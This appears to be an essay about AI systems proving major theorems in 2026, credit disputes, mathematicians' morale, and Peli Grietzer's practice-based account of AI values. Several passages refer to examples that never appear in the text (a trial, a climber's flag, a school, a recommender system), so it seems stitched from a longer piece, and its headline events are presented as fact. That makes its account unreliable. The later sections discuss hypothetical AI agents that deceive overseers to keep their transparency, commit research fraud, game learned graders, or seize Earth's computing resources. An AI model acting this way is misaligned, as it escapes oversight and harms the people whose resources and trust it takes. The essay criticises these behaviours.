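In research, mathematicians want more from a proof than evidence of its author's ability, and machines now supply some of what they want. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether their solutions can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can, because the fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it.

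The same article describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI says his prompts couldn't have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that the breakdown can happen without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote about it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

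A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, also appeared that month. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude produced it in about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Members of the Lean community independently compiled it and confirmed that it passes, but people did not yet understand it. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

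These events affect at least four different goods, which depend on history in different ways.

| Good | What someone would have to check | Dependence on history |
|---|---|---|
| A known theorem | The finished proof | None, once the proof exists |
| Human understanding | What people can now explain and use | Instrumental |
| Credit | Who did what, when, and with whose ideas | Constitutive |
| Doing mathematics | Who did the work | Constitutive |

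For someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, the 17 million lines are enough.

Understanding is a state of mind, so people could in principle gain it by studying a machine's proof. The Turkish trial is a reason to doubt that having the answer is enough. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch, both of MIT's mathematics department, propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire, instead of treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. This is much like the school's solution. A paper used to be good evidence of its author's understanding, but it is weaker evidence now that a model can produce a decent result within an hour.

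Reading a proof can't settle who deserves credit for it. Two teams could publish the same argument word for word, even if one found it independently and the other heard the main idea from a colleague. Buckmaster's complaint is about where an idea came from, and some of the evidence about the prompts is presumably in OpenAI's own logs. As with the climber's flag, the party with a stake in the answer keeps the record. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to move away from an "ownership culture" based on priority and publications. That would make these disputes matter less, but they would be just as hard to resolve.

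### What is left for the mathematician to do

If a machine proves a theorem for you, you miss the experience of proving it, just as you miss the climb if a helicopter takes you to the summit. But people still climb Everest although others have reached the top, and you can still work out your own proof of a theorem that a machine has proved for somebody else.

The machine can take away the chance to discover something that nobody knew. That chance depends on what other people have done as well as on what you have done. DeepTech reports that an Italian mathematician who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript at almost the same time as Claude's proof. The proof changed the place of those 12 years of work in the history of mathematics, though not the work itself.

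Younger mathematicians seem to feel this loss. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to DeepTech, more than three quarters said the speed of AI progress was reducing their motivation to do research. Of those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked using it, and many respondents paid for it themselves because they feared falling behind.

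The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also asked about intentions, and some who expect to leave will stay. It is hard to tell how much of the distress is about mathematics itself and how much is about jobs, which academics could in principle keep under new hiring rules. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at his career stage, and he has used it to prove new theorems. He also thinks mathematicians urgently need to work out what to protect.

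### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that human flourishing, which includes mathematics, art and friendship, is neither a state of the world nor a trajectory that an AI should optimise. He therefore rejects a utility over histories as a way to protect the activity of doing mathematics, even though a history can record who did the work.

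Grietzer starts with a puzzle about what a mathematician is aiming at. If her work is good only as a means to something else, it is hard to say what that is, because working on mathematics seemed to be a large part of the good. If her work is good only in itself, it becomes a kind of ritual in which progress doesn't matter, but mathematicians plainly do want to make progress. He proposes that she is trying to contribute well to a process that has no final goal. She wants mathematics to flourish, and she pursues this by doing good mathematics. He summarizes this as "promote x x-ingly", and he thinks it also describes how people care about art, romance and honesty.

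Grietzer adapts the term *practice* from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources for acting. The network holds together because actions that score well by its standards usually lead to more high-scoring actions later. In mathematics, the actions include proving and explaining, the standards include rigour and elegance, and the resources include notation and earlier theorems. A good proof gives other people a method they can use and improves their sense of what to try next. Grietzer compares this to health. A healthy tiger's body maintains itself, so being healthy now tends to make the tiger healthy five minutes from now. This tendency is an essential part of a definition of health, though not the whole of it.

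His main evidence comes from Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many qualities, such as strength, clarity and elegance, but thinks that the very best work also belongs to a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to new ones. Tao also observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with others, and tentatively suggests that a single notion of good mathematics lies behind them all.

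If freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, Grietzer treats that connection as evidence that freedom has value of its own. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, and a consequentialist may suspect that freedom is valuable only as a means to health and comfort. But physicists who defend quantum mechanics by mentioning its useful applications usually don't mean that it is worth no more than those applications. Grietzer's view makes the line between instrumental and constitutive dependence less sharp, since a good proof matters partly because it leads to more good mathematics.

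The theory requires that doing good mathematics actually promotes good mathematics. Grietzer requires only that, *among mathematical actions*, the best work is usually also about the best for the future of the field. There are exceptions. If a billionaire promised to give the field $100 billion if the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would greatly help the field without being good mathematics.

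The events of 2026 are a more serious difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis is a very strong theorem, but a proof that nobody understands gives other mathematicians little to build on. Such results, however impressive, could also shrink the field if they lead students to leave. Grietzer could reply that by Tao's standard the proof won't be excellent until someone has drawn ideas from it. He could also say that AI systems might carry on the practice themselves. Mathematics would then continue, but without the human activity that the argument was meant to explain.

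### Why an AI would need the same kind of reasoning

Grietzer thinks that an AI must also deliberate in this way to support human practices. One reason is that someone who tries to change mathematics by publishing a proof lets other mathematicians decide whether it is worth building on. Someone who uses bribery or fraud to spread what they believe is true bypasses that judgement, so the field then depends on one person's theory of where it ought to go. Following the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, Grietzer argues that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably resort to such methods. An AI that maximised the amount of good mathematics might use them far more effectively.

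Another reason is that quantities such as "overall philosophical excellence" make sense only within a practice. If Aristotle's work is among the best philosophy ever written, a maximiser has to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece, and whether the second copy is worth as much as the first. A philosopher deciding what to write next never faces these questions, and Grietzer thinks any answer would be arbitrary. The objection is strongest for an extremely powerful AI, since one that only helps with a philosophy journal wouldn't face them either.

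Grietzer makes the same argument about safety. An AI that tried to maximise its own lifetime transparency might deceive people today to stop them from making it less transparent tomorrow. He wants an AI that promotes transparency transparently, so that it cares about being open in the future but won't use deception to get there. The idea is attractive, but the essay offers no experiments showing that training can produce such an AI, or that its values would be as stable as he expects.

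### Writing the practice as a utility function

The obvious reply is that a rich enough utility over histories could capture all of this. It could give a high score to histories in which people advance mathematics by good work, and a low score to those in which someone advances it by fraud. Grietzer concedes in his notes that a utility function can describe the behaviour he has in mind, though he thinks it would look unnatural. He even gives a recipe for one. For each possible action, the agent adds two scores:

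score of an action = quality of the action + expected quality of the agent's later actions

Both scores have an upper limit, and the second score's limit is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3, and a mathematician has three options.

| Action | Quality now (at most 10) | Score for later quality (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound research paper | 9 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| A careful survey that opens up new problems | 8 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
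| A fraudulent paper that wins a huge grant | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent writes the survey, giving up a little quality now for better work later. But it will never give up more than 3 points of present quality, however much good mathematics the grant would pay for.

A simpler utility over histories, which adds up the quality of everything the agent does, gives a different result. Suppose the fraud would let the agent write ten later papers of quality 9 instead of ten of quality 7. The fraudulent history scores 1 + 90 = 91, and the history that starts with the sound paper scores 9 + 70 = 79, so the agent commits the fraud.

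Grietzer's rule avoids this by giving special weight to whatever the agent is doing now. The rule therefore changes from day to day, like the rankings that forbid an agent's own present violations, and isn't a single U(h). The reply is still correct, because some U(h) would fit any behaviour, including this one. But it doesn't help a designer who hasn't already worked out what good mathematics is.

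A changing standard makes the designer's task harder. Tao thinks that the standard for good mathematics should depend on the state of the field, and that mathematicians should keep debating it. A utility function that fixed today's standard would ignore anything they learned later. One that used their future standard would give the agent a reason to make that standard easier to meet, just as the recommender system gained by changing its users' tastes. Grietzer answers that an agent should influence the standard only by producing work that others find excellent. A designer could write that condition into U(h) as well, so here too the two sides can agree on the behaviour they want.

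They also face the same practical problem, because something has to rate the quality of each action. Grietzer suggests training an agent on a language model's ratings, then using that agent to build a better rater that human experts approve of. This might work, but models trained with a learned grader that scored each step of a solution found empty steps that scored well, and it is much harder to judge whether mathematics is excellent than whether a step is correct.

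### Paying for the computers

Grietzer himself raises a further problem. A mathematician is doing mathematics when she writes a proof, but it is less clear whether she is when she picks up her pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. An AI mathematician might open a programming tool, search for recent papers, or take over the Earth's resources for computing power. If all of these count as parts of doing mathematics, "promote mathematics mathematically" permits the takeover too.

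The numbers above show why this is hard to fix from within mathematics. Suppose the rater gives 0 for present quality to anything that isn't itself mathematical work. Seizing a data centre then scores at most 3, and the agent writes its survey instead. But taking the bus also scores at most 3, so the agent never gets to the office. If the rater instead counts the bus ride as part of a good day's mathematics, it needs a reason not to count the seizure too. The quality of the resulting proof can't be that reason, since a proof found on stolen computers may be just as elegant.

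Grietzer first suggests pairing each practice with *support practices*, such as coaching, fundraising or maintaining buildings, which have standards of their own. A good couples' therapist, for example, helps a relationship without taking it over. Grietzer admits that this isn't enough, because an AI therapist could treat a couple on Mars with perfect tact while stripping the Earth for computing power to serve them better.

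His final answer is that virtues such as kindness, honesty and respect have to govern every activity, including the search for resources. He treats these virtues as practices too, with the same two-part score. This permits taking the bus but not seizing the data centre. The answer is sensible, but the limit then comes from general ethics and not from the practice of mathematics.

Mathematics has its own rules about at least one resource, ideas. Buckmaster's complaint appeals to one of them, that people should acknowledge where a method came from. But those rules don't cover computing power. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 hours of machine time, or about a century. Kindness and honesty would rule out stealing that time, but two kind and honest people could disagree about whether to use it for fluid flow or medical research.
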